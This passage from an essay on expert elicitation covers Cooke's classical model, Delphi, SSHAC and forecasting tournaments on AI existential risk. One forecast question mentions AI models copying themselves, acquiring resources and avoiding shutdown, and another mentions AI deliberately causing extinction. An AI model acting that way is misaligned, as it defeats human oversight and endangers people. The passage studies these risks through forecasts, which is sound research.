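Two language models independently extracted each speaker's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions with the source text and produced a final one. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains. They found no invented content, and neither had reservations about 196 of the chains.

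A typical chain had five premises, and speakers left at least one premise unstated for 76% of the conclusions. They omitted value judgements and definitions most often, about 40% of the time. This is awkward for anyone who wants people to give reasons for their credences, since a person can leave out a premise simply because it seems obvious.

For existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The researchers then used the models to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled all their other disagreements.

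| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists disagreed about current facts only half as often as expected, given how often they mentioned those facts. They disagreed much more than expected about causes and about what will happen. Koçak and colleagues found that disputes over values and definitions played a larger part in arguments about AI companions, although that sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

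One of the pairs that Koçak and colleagues discuss is the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether helpful AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the long history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider debate as one between design and emergence, in which optimists think AI's makers can shape and control it, while pessimists expect abilities and failures that nobody foresaw.

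These disagreements are mostly about alignment, harm and disempowerment, the same steps that divided Carlsmith's reviewers. The match is suggestive, but podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that formed their views. The study also assigns no probabilities, so it can't measure how much of a hundredfold gap comes from any one premise. And because most of the paired speakers never argued with each other, it can't show whether finding the source of a disagreement would change anyone's mind.

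## Structured elicitation of expert judgement

Carlsmith could give reasons for each of his premises, but he couldn't show that a premise deserved a probability of 40% rather than 20%. Engineers, doctors and volcanologists have the same difficulty, because much of their knowledge comes from experience they can't fully put into words. Structured elicitation gives other people an indirect reason to accept an expert's number, because the number came from a procedure they had grounds to trust before they saw the result. Several of these procedures grew out of nuclear safety, where an early attempt to estimate the risk of accidents encountered problems.

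### The Reactor Safety Study

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of serious accidents at American nuclear power plants. The team traced chains of failures, such as a pipe breaking and a pump then failing to start, and calculated the probability of each chain. Where they had few records of a failure, they relied on engineers' judgement. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes the result as the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind. Hanauer, an official who supported the project, had worried beforehand: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

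Critics attacked the study for incomplete data, flawed calculations and too little outside review. In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Lewis said in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group admired the method and had no reason to think the estimated risk was too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979.

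EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, agreed with most of Lewis's criticisms but defended the study's risk estimate. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study had probably overstated the risk and, at worst, had understated it by less than a factor of four.

Serious accidents were too rare to settle that dispute. But researchers can test whether experts understate their uncertainty by asking them other questions, with answers that can be checked. If an expert gives many ranges and is 90% sure of each, about nine in ten should contain the true value.

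### Cooke's conditions for a rational consensus

In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method of elicitation around this kind of test. He called it the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing in statistics. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, distinguish three goals that a study might have. A census describes the spread of opinion among experts. A political consensus gives equal weight to groups with different interests. A rational consensus, which is Cooke's aim, requires the group to agree on a method for combining the experts' answers before anyone knows what the answer will be. The method has to meet four conditions:

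- **Scrutability.** Reviewers can examine all the data, including the experts' names and answers, and can reproduce the results.
- **Empirical control.** Analysts check the quality of the experts' judgements against facts.
- **Neutrality.** The method encourages experts to state their true opinions and doesn't bias the result.
- **Fairness.** Nobody judges the experts before their answers have been scored.

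The published studies only partly meet the first condition, since they name the experts but don't reveal who gave which answer.

Anyone who rejects the result afterwards has to show that the method violated some necessary condition of a rational consensus. A company might reject it because it is bad for business, but Cooke and Goossens don't count that as rational dissent. But nobody has to adopt the result as a personal credence. If Ana and Ben commissioned a panel on engineered pandemics and it arrived at 2%, Ana could keep believing 0.1% and still accept 2% as the basis for a shared budget.

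This kind of agreement is useful, but it puts a heavy burden on dissenters. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that someone may accept all four principles and still reject Cooke's way of applying them. They add that, as far as they know, no critic has named a further condition that his model violates. But Ana may not need to name one, because she could accept that analysts should test the experts and still doubt that these particular tests are relevant to pandemics.

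### How the classical model scores an expert

Experts answer two sets of questions in the same format. The target questions are the ones the study is meant to answer. The test questions come from the same field or a neighbouring one, and the analysts already know the answers or soon will. For example, experts predicting vaccination rates in 2030 might also estimate the rates due to appear in an official report next month.

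For each question, the expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second, and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, meaning that her probabilities match how often she turns out to be right, we know roughly how many true answers should fall in each bin. Suppose an expert answers 20 test questions with the following results.

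| Where the true answer falls | Expected number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% points | 9 | 6 |
| Between the 50% and 95% points | 9 | 6 |
| Above the 95% point | 1 | 4 |

Eight of the 20 answers fall outside her 90% ranges, when we would expect about two. The classical model measures the mismatch with this formula, where *N* is the number of test questions, *s* is the actual share of answers in a bin and *p* is the expected share:

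R = 2N × the sum over all four bins of s × ln(s/p)

The actual shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expected shares are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. So R = 40 × (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3)), or about 12.45, whereas it would be zero if the actual and expected shares were the same.

Her calibration score is the probability that R would be at least this large by chance if her stated probabilities were accurate. Statisticians approximate it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives about 0.006. If the counts had been 2, 8, 8 and 2, her score would have been 0.62.

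An expert can be well calibrated and still give ranges that are too wide to be useful. The information score therefore measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are, compared with spreading them evenly over all the values under consideration. For a percentage between 0 and 100, an expert who gives 20, 50 and 80 as her three values has an information score of 0.23, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 has a score of 1.15. The model averages this score over the questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. The table compares two experts, assuming for simplicity that each expert's ranges are all the same width.

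| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Share of the weight | 95% | 5% |

The bold expert is five times as informative but gets little weight because her calibration score is a hundred times lower. She may get none, since the model excludes experts whose calibration scores fall below a cutoff chosen to maximize the combined answer's score. The combined answer is the weighted average of the remaining experts' probability distributions.

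Cooke proved that, over a large number of questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating their true beliefs. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questions whether they also have this incentive on each individual question.

The scores are also less precise than they appear. Hanea and Nane describe two experts whose answers to ten test questions are identical, except that the first expert's middle value is exactly right on four of them. The first expert scores 0.39 and the second 0.83, because a true value equal to the middle value is counted in the lower bin. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences. They treat any score above about 0.05 as good and recommend at least 15 test questions for a typical study.

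### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

By 2006, analysts had used the classical model with 45 panels, on subjects from volcanoes to option trading. Many of the experts did badly on questions from their own fields. Of the 322 experts whose scores Hanea and Nane collected, 73% had a calibration score below 0.05. This is the strongest argument for testing experts, since a reputation in the field evidently doesn't guarantee reliable probabilities.

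Cooke and Goossens compared the performance-weighted answer with a simple average of the experts' distributions and with the best single expert. The weighted answer beat both in 27 of the 45 panels. In 15 others, one expert received all the weight, so the weighted answer was the same as the best expert's.

The scores can favour an expert whose middle estimates are slightly further from the truth. On a panel about Dutch office rents, one portfolio manager out of five experts received all the weight. The equally weighted combination had middle estimates slightly closer to the truth than the manager's, but its calibration score was much lower because only four of the 16 true values were above those estimates. On another panel, about how radioactive material moves through soil, every expert and every combination scored about 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens found no explanation and attributed the result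 to bad luck and a small panel. Even so, the low scores gave anyone planning to use those experts' answers a reason for caution.

These comparisons are biased towards performance weights because they use the same questions to set the weights and to grade the result. Clemen raised this problem, and Cooke (2008) called it the most important of Clemen's criticisms. Clemen removed one test question at a time, calculated the weights from the others, and checked how well the weighted combination predicted the answer to the removed question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same method and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not across 40.

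Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If the weights depend on how well each expert predicted the tosses, the two get equal weight, and their combined probability of heads is 50%. Now remove one of the tails. The first expert did better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the weight, so the combination gives the missing tail a probability of only 32%. The reverse happens when we remove a head, so the method always shifts weight towards the expert who gave the missing result a lower probability.

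Colson and Cooke therefore tested 33 newer studies by splitting the test questions in many different ways, using 80% to set the weights and 20% to grade the result. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this one-sided would be about one in a thousand. A study with ten test questions leaves only two for grading, so a single study is very weak evidence, but the pattern across all 33 is good evidence.

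The advantage of performance weighting comes from narrower ranges. On the unseen questions, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. Colson and Cooke consider that loss small, because experts' calibration scores often differ by factors of thousands. The trade is probably good for many engineering problems, but it is less attractive for catastrophic risks, where understated uncertainty was the fault Lewis's group found.

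Performance weights also seem to improve best guesses. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report a 43% improvement from using the median of the performance-weighted distribution, compared with 29% for the equally weighted one.

### Delphi and IDEA

Cooke's model uses a formula to combine the experts' answers. The Delphi method instead gives experts a chance to learn from one another, usually without meeting:

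1. Each expert answers the questions privately and gives reasons.
2. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
3. Each expert keeps or revises their answers.
4. The organisers repeat the exchange, often for two or three rounds in all, and report the final answers.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate the group. Exchanging reasons should also remove disagreements that arose only because experts understood a question differently. But experts may move towards the majority just because it is the majority, and a narrower spread of estimates doesn't show whether this has happened.

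The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method that includes open discussion. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes.
2. **Discuss.** The experts compare their estimates and reasons with the help of a facilitator.
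3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

Experts choose the level of confidence for their own ranges because this seems to reduce overconfidence. One might be 60% sure that a value lies between 10 and 40, and another 90% sure that it lies between 5 and 60. The analyst has to adjust for this difference before combining the ranges.

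Organisers can add test questions to either procedure, but neither requires them. Without them, an outsider has reason to believe that the experts understood the problem and heard one another's objections, but has no evidence that they are good at estimating the answer.

### Earthquakes at nuclear sites

In the 1980s, two American studies, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the other by EPRI, used expert panels to estimate how often strong earthquakes would shake the same nuclear sites. Engineers needed these estimates to decide how much shaking a plant should be able to withstand. As the NRC later described, experts disagreed widely within each study, and the two studies' average hazards differed significantly.

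The NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better procedure for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA). R. J. Budnitz, who had been a member of Lewis's review group, was the lead author of its report, NRC's *Recommendations for PSHA* (1997). The committee accepted that geologists can often interpret the same data in several reasonable ways. It concluded that the two studies had differed mainly because of their procedures, not the underlying science.

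A SSHAC study is done at one of four levels, which increase in complexity and cost. At the simplest level, a small team reviews the existing research, and at the most demanding, a full panel of experts takes part in a series of workshops. Participants have to evaluate all credible models, including their rivals', instead of defending their own.

The team then draws a logic tree, in which each branch is a different scientific assumption with a weight. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.7 to a model in which a damaging earthquake occurs once in 10,000 years, and 0.3 to a model in which one occurs once in 1,000 years. The weighted average is 3.7 in 10,000 per year. But the team also reports both branches, so an engineer can see that the experts haven't ruled out either model.

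The finished tree should show where most opinion lies within what SSHAC calls the "informed technical community", and how far the remaining views extend on either side. The NRC calls this community a hypothetical construct because it consists of specialists who are imagined to all know the data for the site. It resembles the reasonable observer of the shared-reasons requirement, except that the community can hold a range of views, while the observer is supposed to have one credence. The team cannot poll a hypothetical community, so it has to judge what the members would think.

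Cooke and Goossens quote the committee's guidance that an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. Suppose four experts each put the annual chance of a damaging earthquake at one in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at one in 1,000. The average is about one in 4,800 with equal weights, but about one in 50,000 if the fifth expert has a weight of 1/100. The estimate therefore changes about tenfold depending on how many absent specialists the team thinks would agree with her. In Cooke's model, her weight would depend on her answers to the test questions, however unusual her opinion.

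SSHAC provides weaker evidence than Cooke's model that any particular expert is right, but it doesn't need to show this. People who disagree about the best model can still agree that a study has included every model worth considering. Agreement on this range can be enough if a nuclear plant would be safe under every model given much weight.

### A Delphi study of AI risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably severe damage to things like democracy and privacy.

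The experts answered once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | No new safeguards (95% interval) | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
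| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Without new safeguards, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With new safeguards, it stayed above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

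These numbers are high, but the threshold for financial loss is fairly low. Carlsmith equates $1 trillion with six Hurricane Katrinas, which would put a single Katrina above the threshold. The figures are therefore very weak evidence about the chance of extinction. We also can't add the 18 risks together, because one event could belong to several of them.

The averages could also hide large differences. An average of 21.5% could result from every expert saying about 20%, or from a quarter of them saying 80% and the rest 2%. The intervals in the table show how precisely the study measured the average, not how far apart the experts were. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes after three rounds. They disagreed more about misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power than about risks such as cybercrime,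 for which there is some historical record.

The experts agreed more about who was vulnerable and who was responsible. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% matched it exactly. When the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings met this standard, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle many disputes about vulnerability. Disputes about responsibility, such as whether a company that rents out computers should answer for what its customers do with them, often depend on values.

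An outsider also has reasons to be cautious about the panel. Only 20% of the 826 invitees whom the organisers could track took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to do so. Each expert rated risks from their own speciality, and people who study a risk may find it especially alarming. The organisers set no test questions, so they had no way to give more weight to experts with better judgement.

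### Risk models for AI-enabled cyberattacks

Questions about smaller steps are easier to check. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If AI increased each factor by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold.

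Nine cybersecurity experts followed the IDEA protocol for one of the models, which concerned ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They estimated each factor assuming that attackers had an AI system that could complete a particular hacking task. Each expert made 50 estimates per round, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks of increasing difficulty. Between rounds, superforecasters led an online workshop where the experts discussed their reasons.

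The experts' estimates of probabilities were much closer together than their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. But their estimates of quantities also moved further apart as the AI's task became harder, which suggests they were less sure what more capable systems would mean in practice. One expert gave a number that was a third of the starting figure for attacks without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks. Mistakes like these would be almost impossible to notice in a single estimate of the total risk.

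Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. These correlations don't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

Since human experts were scarce, the researchers used an AI language model for the other eight scenarios and told it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which the human experts had also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's. The model also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system. The five simulated specialists'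 estimates were closer together than the humans' were, but they all came from the same model, so their agreement is poor evidence that they were right.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They publish the figures so that experts who disagree can identify the particular number they reject. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), adds that there is still too little data on harm from AI to validate such models. This could change for cyberattacks, because companies and police forces record many of them every year.

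### The lack of test questions for extinction

Cooke and Goossens think that expert judgement is suitable only for quantities that people can't measure in practice but that resemble others they can. For example, toxicologists can't poison people to find a lethal dose, but they have data on other species. Expert judgement is unnecessary for the speed of light, because physicists have measured it, and unavailable for the wishes of a god, because that subject has no experts in the relevant sense.

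The test questions must closely resemble the questions the experts are being consulted on. Cooke and Goossens cite research showing that skill at general-knowledge questions doesn't predict skill in an expert's own field. Hanea and Nane prefer test questions that ask for predictions about the same subject, and would use past facts from a neighbouring subject only as a last resort. In one study, researchers wanted to know how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect. They tested the experts on the same parasite in another oyster species, and on a related parasite in the same oyster species.

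An analyst could do something similar for the early stages of an engineered pandemic. Virologists could predict how many laboratory infections a country will report next year, or how long a new vaccine will take to pass its trials. Accurate predictions would be a reason to trust their judgement about laboratory accidents and vaccines. They would be a much weaker reason to trust their judgement about whether governments could keep food and electricity flowing after a billion deaths, and weaker still about whether the last survivors would recover.

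The difficulty is that nobody has a set of comparable civilisations to test the estimates on, and people can't be scored on predictions of their own extinction. The number of cases needed isn't impossibly large. If Ben's 10% were right for each of 50 independent cases like the one he and Ana disagree about, there would be only a 0.5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in any of them, so 50 cases without one would be enough to discredit his estimate.

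Cooke and Goossens write that if analysts can't find relevant test questions, a rational consensus "is not a feasible goal" and a study should settle for a census or a political consensus. A panel on human extinction can report what its members believe and why, but no test question is close enough to extinction to show that any of them is a good judge of it.

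## What happens when disagreeing experts exchange reasons

Experts might correct one another's estimates of extinction risk even if nobody can test those estimates. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have twice brought together people who disagreed about existential risk, encouraged them to share their best arguments, and compared their probabilities before and after.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

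The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 forecasters (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats and similar subjects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers expected the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead the two groups to similar answers.

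Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only specialists or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team read another team's summary of its reasoning and could revise its numbers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers could not grade forecasts of extinction by 2100 in time to reward them, so on distant questions participants also predicted what other participants would say.

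*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the final medians for AI. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction through AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The specialists also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for extinction from nuclear war and from biological threats, but the two groups differed most on AI. Even there, the gap between the groups' medians was smaller than the disagreement among the AI experts. In the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for the middle half of those experts, the highest estimate is 48 times the lowest.

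Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other's views in four months of discussion. The two groups often agreed about AI in the near future but still disagreed about extinction. They did about equally well on the 38 short-range questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so those results gave neither side an obvious reason to defer to the other.

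### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Readers of the results suspected that the participants hadn't engaged properly. AI was one topic among many, some of the experts may never have encountered the main arguments that AI could cause extinction, and team discussion had dwindled. The institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues published their findings in 2024, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

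The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

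All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks they argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

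| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The concerned group's median estimate implied odds about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. The other side's arguments contributed little to this modest narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4 that March. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Another of the six had found that early humans were less destructive to related species than the participant had assumed.

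Some of the sceptics' revisions show how a reason can change a very small estimate. One sceptic had put the risk at 0.000001%, then estimated a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. A person who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten. The sceptic then raised it again at a later point, "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

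### How far a crux would move one person

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's credence in the disputed claim. They and the organisers proposed about 250. Participants then gave forecasts on 33, spending about ten minutes on each, and studied four in more depth. Nearly all these questions would have an answer by 2030.

A good crux has to be both important and uncertain. If an event would change Ben's mind completely but he is sure that it won't happen, he doesn't expect to learn much by waiting for it. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two considerations in a measure that they call value of information. Let C be the crux event and U the catastrophe. Then:

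value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D measures how far a credence has moved from *q* to *p*, using base-10 logarithms:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The result is how much a person expects learning about C to improve a forecast of U, under a scoring rule that uses the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome.

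Suppose that C is a laboratory accident that kills at least 1,000 people by 2030. Ben gives a 10% probability to a catastrophe from an engineered pandemic. He thinks the accident has a 20% chance of happening and would raise his credence in the catastrophe to 30%. His credence if there is no accident must then be 5%, because 20% of 30% plus 80% of 5% makes 10%. D is 0.067 if the accident happens and 0.007 if it doesn't, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.067 + 0.8 × 0.007, or about 0.019. A perfect crux, which would tell him whether the catastrophe will occur, would have a value of 0.141. Learning whether the accident happens therefore has about 14% of the value of a perfect crux for Ben.

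Ana starts at 0.1%. She gives the accident a 1% chance and would move to 1% if it happened. For her the value is only 0.00006, or about 2% of her maximum, even though the accident would multiply her credence by ten. Anyone with a very low estimate must, to be coherent, think such a large increase unlikely. Ana can't give more than a 10% chance to an event that would take her from 0.1% to 1%, because the chance of the event multiplied by 1% can't exceed her current 0.1%.

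### How far a crux would narrow the gap

Learning the answer to a crux can change both people's credences without bringing them closer. The second measure, value of discrimination, is the present disagreement minus the average disagreement once the answer is known. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by applying D in both directions and adding the results. For a yes-or-no question, this sum equals the difference between the two credences multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of their odds. Ana's and Ben's credences initially differ by 0.099 and their odds by a factor of 111, so their disagreement is 0.099 × 2.05, or 0.202.

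| | Ben | Ana | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 0.1% | 0.202 |
| If the accident happens | 30% | 1% | 0.472 |
| If it doesn't | 5% | 0.09% | 0.087 |

To average the last two rows, we need a probability for the accident. Ana and Ben disagree about that too, so the study takes the geometric mean of their odds. Ben's odds are 1 to 4 and Ana's are 1 to 99, which gives about 1 to 20, or 4.8%. The expected disagreement is then 0.048 × 0.472 + 0.952 × 0.087, or about 0.105. The value of discrimination is 0.202 − 0.105, roughly half the original disagreement.

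Much of this crux's apparent value comes from the compromise probability, which neither Ana nor Ben holds. By Ben's own probabilities, the expected gap between their estimates is 9.7 percentage points, barely below the current 9.9. By Ana's, it is 5.2 points, because she is almost certain that the accident won't happen and that Ben will then lower his estimate to 5%. The measure is useful for ranking cruxes, but it doesn't show that both people expect to agree more.

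### The strongest cruxes

The table gives the median forecasts for some of the most informative events. For comparison, the groups began at 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
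| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster gives at least 5% to extinction through AI | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

For each group, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question about alignment researchers would give the median concerned participant 2.4% of the maximum information and the median sceptic none. The median sceptic would learn most from the question about superforecasters, at 1.2%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that participants probably thought good evidence must have turned up if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, rather than planning to follow the crowd. Each group therefore had an indirect reason for changing its mind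 that the other didn't accept.

The question that narrowed the gap most concerned METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Participants estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The median estimate was 25% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics. This question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

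In the pair with the median result, one person put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the other at 0.2%. A positive finding from METR would move them to 30.5% and 0.22%, and a negative one to 19.4% and just under 0.2%. On the study's measure, learning METR's result should remove about 5% of their disagreement, or roughly one percentage point of a gap of almost 23. The gap would shrink only if METR found nothing, because the more concerned person would then become less worried.

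Some cruxes would widen the gap on this measure. In the median pair for the alignment researchers' question, the concerned person started at 30% and would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried, or rise to about 34% if they didn't. The sceptic, at 0.0000001%, wouldn't move either way. The expected disagreement therefore grows by about 10%, but only because the compromise probability that the researchers become less worried is lower than the concerned person's own. Using that person's own probabilities, their expected estimate stays at 30%.

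Participants also disagreed about what an event would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, ten of the 22 would become more worried about AI, eight would become less worried and four wouldn't change. Each group had people on both sides. Some reasoned that such growth would require dangerously powerful AI, and others that it would show people could control powerful AI. So even a dramatic and easily measured event might not give everyone a reason to change their views in the same direction.

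These conditional forecasts are unstable. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 37% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. When participants spent about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%. Concerned participants also expected most policy changes to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them within weeks because of new attention from policymakers.

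### Longer horizons and agreement on timing

The groups were much closer on a broader question that one participant suggested. It covered extinction through AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, and a drop in typical well-being to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
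| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the full 1,000-year period, the concerned group gave about 40% to a very bad outcome and the sceptics about 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result because it means that even some sceptics see a real chance of disaster. Most of the convergence comes from adding milder outcomes, and less of it from the longer period. Before 2100, the groups' estimates differ by a factor of about 170 for existential catastrophe and less than five for the broader set that includes milder outcomes. Extending the period to 1,000 years reduces the factor to 1.3.

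The totals also reflect concerns about different outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 12% probability to AI deliberately causing extinction before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Of the outcomes listed, sceptics gave the largest probabilities to those involving low well-being, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to watch everybody. Two people could therefore agree on a total of 35% but want governments to prevent different things.

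Experts can also agree about when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about its risks. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the sceptics. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy such systems widely. If the sceptics now expected capable AI sooner, they could keep all three arguments and hardly change their estimate of the probability of extinction.

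### A talk at Harvard

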